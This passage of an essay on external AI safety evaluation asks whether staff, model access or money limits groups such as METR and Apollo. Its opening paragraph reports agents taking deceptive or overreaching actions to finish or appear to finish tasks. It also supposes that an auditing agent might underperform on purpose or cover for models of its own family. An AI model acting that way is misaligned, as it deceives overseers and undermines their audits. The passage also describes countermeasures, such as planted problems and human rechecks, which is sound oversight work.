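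The model might also do the work badly on purpose. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. Searching thousands of records for signs of misbehaviour is that kind of task. An agent from the same family as the models under investigation may share their faults and might fail to report them.

Evaluators can reduce these risks by planting known problems in the records and counting how many the agent finds, having people recheck a random sample, or running the analysis again with another developer's model. A model whose weights anyone can download could run on the company's own machines, so no secrets would have to leave. All of this takes staff time, which should be subtracted from any savings from automation.

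### How to tell which limit binds

Evaluators could settle much of this argument by publishing a short record of the assessments they turned down, shortened or narrowed, and why. METR's eight assessments don't show what it would have done with ten more people or another month of access.

A few observations would help show whether staff, access or money is the limit. If companies offered employee-level access to any qualified evaluator and the places stayed empty, staff would be the limit. If METR filled its vacancies and still got access for only eight weeks, or to only one training run, the limit would be access. If evaluators had enough staff and access but still cut test runs to save tokens, that would point to money.

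Pay is harder to interpret. If METR fills its jobs quickly by paying more, its staff shortage was partly due to a lack of money. But the field gains only if the new staff come from outside it. Checking this would require the total number of evaluators across all organisations, which nobody seems to publish.

The end of Apollo's pilot next year will help show whether access or staff is the limit. It would suggest access if OpenAI refuses to renew the pilot on broader terms even though Apollo has a team ready to continue, and staff if another developer offers Apollo the same access but all its qualified people are still busy at OpenAI.
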